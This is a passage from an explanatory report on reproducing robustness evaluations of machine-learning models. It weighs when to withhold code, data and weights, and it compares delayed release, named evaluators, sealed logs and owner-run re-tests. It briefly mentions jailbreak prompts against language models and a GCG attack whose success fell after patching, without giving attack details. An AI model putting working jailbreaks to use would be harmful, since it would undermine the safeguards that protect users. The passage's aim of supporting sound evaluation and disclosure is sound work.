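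Files in permanent storage can still stop working, so Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *Living Artifacts*, propose that other researchers should be able to update an artefact after publication. For a robustness test, the archive should keep the original version beside the updated one, because a newer attack library might change the score. Language models may reduce reviewers' work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes tools that discard most of the submissions that lack runnable code and build a software environment for many of the others.

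None of this tests whether the attack was strong enough.

### The case for and against withholding material

Authors often withhold material without explaining why. In the 2023 study, 269 papers used data that the authors had collected but not made available, and 243 of them gave no reason. In the other 26, the authors explained that the data were proprietary or sensitive, such as personal information.

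Hicsonmez and colleagues reject two common excuses for withholding code. They argue that if a team had no time to tidy its code, its results may be untidy too, and that if the programmer has left, the team should have prepared the code earlier. They are less strict about commercial secrecy, but they argue that a paper has little scientific value unless it contains enough detail for others to rebuild the method, in which case secrecy gains the company only a little time.

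That dilemma is less severe for a robustness claim, because a company can keep its training method secret and still let a second party test the model. But if the company also withholds the model, readers have to trust the score it reports.

The main argument for releasing code and trained models is that other people can find errors. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 checklist that even the most careful robustness evaluation can have subtle but fundamental flaws, and that releasing them is one of the most useful ways to get a correct result eventually. The many defences that failed a later re-evaluation support this view.

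There are four serious reasons to withhold something anyway:

- **Misuse of an attack.** Someone could use a working jailbreak prompt immediately. Guidance for artefact reviewers in secartifacts' *Badges* accordingly expects authors to make artefacts available unless doing so would endanger someone. This reason seldom justifies hiding the settings of a standard attack such as PGD, which anyone can already download.
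- **Private images.** Patients and photographed passers-by may not have agreed to publication, and a checkpoint trained on their pictures may reveal something about them too.
- **Commercial models.** Published weights let competitors copy the product, and they also make white-box attacks on it much easier.
- **Secret test items.** Secrecy keeps the items out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from spotting wrong labels or badly written requests.

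Releasing an attack can prompt developers to make the system safer, which makes the original result harder to repeat. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of one attack, GCG, on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the release of a collection of jailbreaks. OpenAI had probably patched the models. A second party who ran the same prompts afterwards could have wrongly concluded that the original figure was too high.

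Released code can also make the computer that runs it less secure. One artefact in the 2025 study turned off a standard protection against attacks on the computer's memory and left it off, and the instructions did not mention this. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues that reviewers should check artefacts for such risks as well as checking that the code works. A second party should run unfamiliar attack code on an isolated machine.

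### Between full release and none

Authors who have a good reason to withhold something can still let others check part of the test:

| Arrangement | Repeat it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release after a delay | Any kind, once the delay ends | The tested model may no longer be available |
| Access for named evaluators | Any kind, within the terms of access | The owner may choose the evaluators |
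| Result files with scoring code | A check of the score only | Someone could have forged the files |
| Sealed logs | A later check of what the tester recorded | The log could have been false when sealed |
| Re-run on the owner's machines | A re-run, or a re-evaluation if outsiders may bring attacks | The owner could substitute another model |
| Independent server | A re-run by a neutral party | High cost |

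**Delayed release** suits attacks that a provider can fix. The tester tells the provider about the attack, agrees on a release date, and publishes once users are protected. To keep the result repeatable, the provider must save the unpatched model and let a second party test it in isolation. The report should give the release date, because open-ended promises are unreliable. In the 2023 study, about 1% of papers promised code or linked to an empty repository, sometimes still years after publication.

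Named evaluators can see all the test material if they agree to keep it confidential. Some artefact committees already work this way. For two of the 21 USENIX Security papers that the 2023 team followed up, only the committee had seen the data, because it came from real users. MLCommons likewise lets authorised auditors see its private prompts. Everyone else has to trust the evaluators, so the report should state who they were, what they saw and which results they obtained.

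**Result files** are the least demanding option. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their model's predictions and the code that calculates the score, so that a reviewer can recalculate it. Five experienced reviewers who tried this needed about five minutes to check a short scoring program and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. The check catches mistakes in calculating or copying a score, but not forged predictions. Forgery is harder in a robustness test if the second party can send the altered images to the model.

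Hicsonmez and colleagues also want authors to submit their experiment logs, which seldom contain anything private and which most researchers already record. A useful log of an attack would show the loss at each step, so a reader could tell without running any code whether the search had stopped too early.

**Sealing** makes a private log useful in a later dispute. The tester publishes the log's checksum with the report and keeps the log itself. If a customer doubts a reported robust accuracy of 56%, an auditor whom both sides accept can open the log, recalculate the checksum to confirm that nobody has altered the log since publication, and count the correct answers. A count of 5,600 out of 10,000 would confirm that the tester reported what it had recorded, but the checksum cannot show that the log was accurate when the tester sealed it.

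**A re-run on the owner's machines** protects the weights while allowing a white-box attack. The second party sends its attack code, the owner checks that the code doesn't copy the model, and the owner releases only the scores and selected images. The original report can include the checkpoint's checksum, and an observer can watch the owner recalculate it before the run, which makes it harder to substitute a different model. The second party must be able to run its own attack, because with only the original program it can confirm the score but not challenge the robustness claim.

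An independent server that runs private code would remove the need to trust the code's owner. Hicsonmez and colleagues imagine one that also writes a report and uses a language model to check the code for tricks such as stored answers. They doubt that anyone will build it soon, because it would be expensive to run and secure. A server only for robustness tests might be more practical, since testing an existing checkpoint requires no training. A strong attack can still take a lot of computing time, however.

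Developers can also let outside evaluators work inside the company, but on-site access alone is not enough to repeat a test. To re-run an earlier test, the evaluators need the exact model that the developer tested, which may no longer be the one on sale, and the original inputs, settings and answers. To re-evaluate the claim, they need permission and computing time to run their own attacks. They also need the right to publish a result that contradicts the developer's. Otherwise, readers who see no published objection cannot tell whether the evaluators confirmed the score or the company blocked their objection. Even with all these rights, the evaluators can repeat the test only while the company keeps the old model, and other laboratories cannot repeat it at all.
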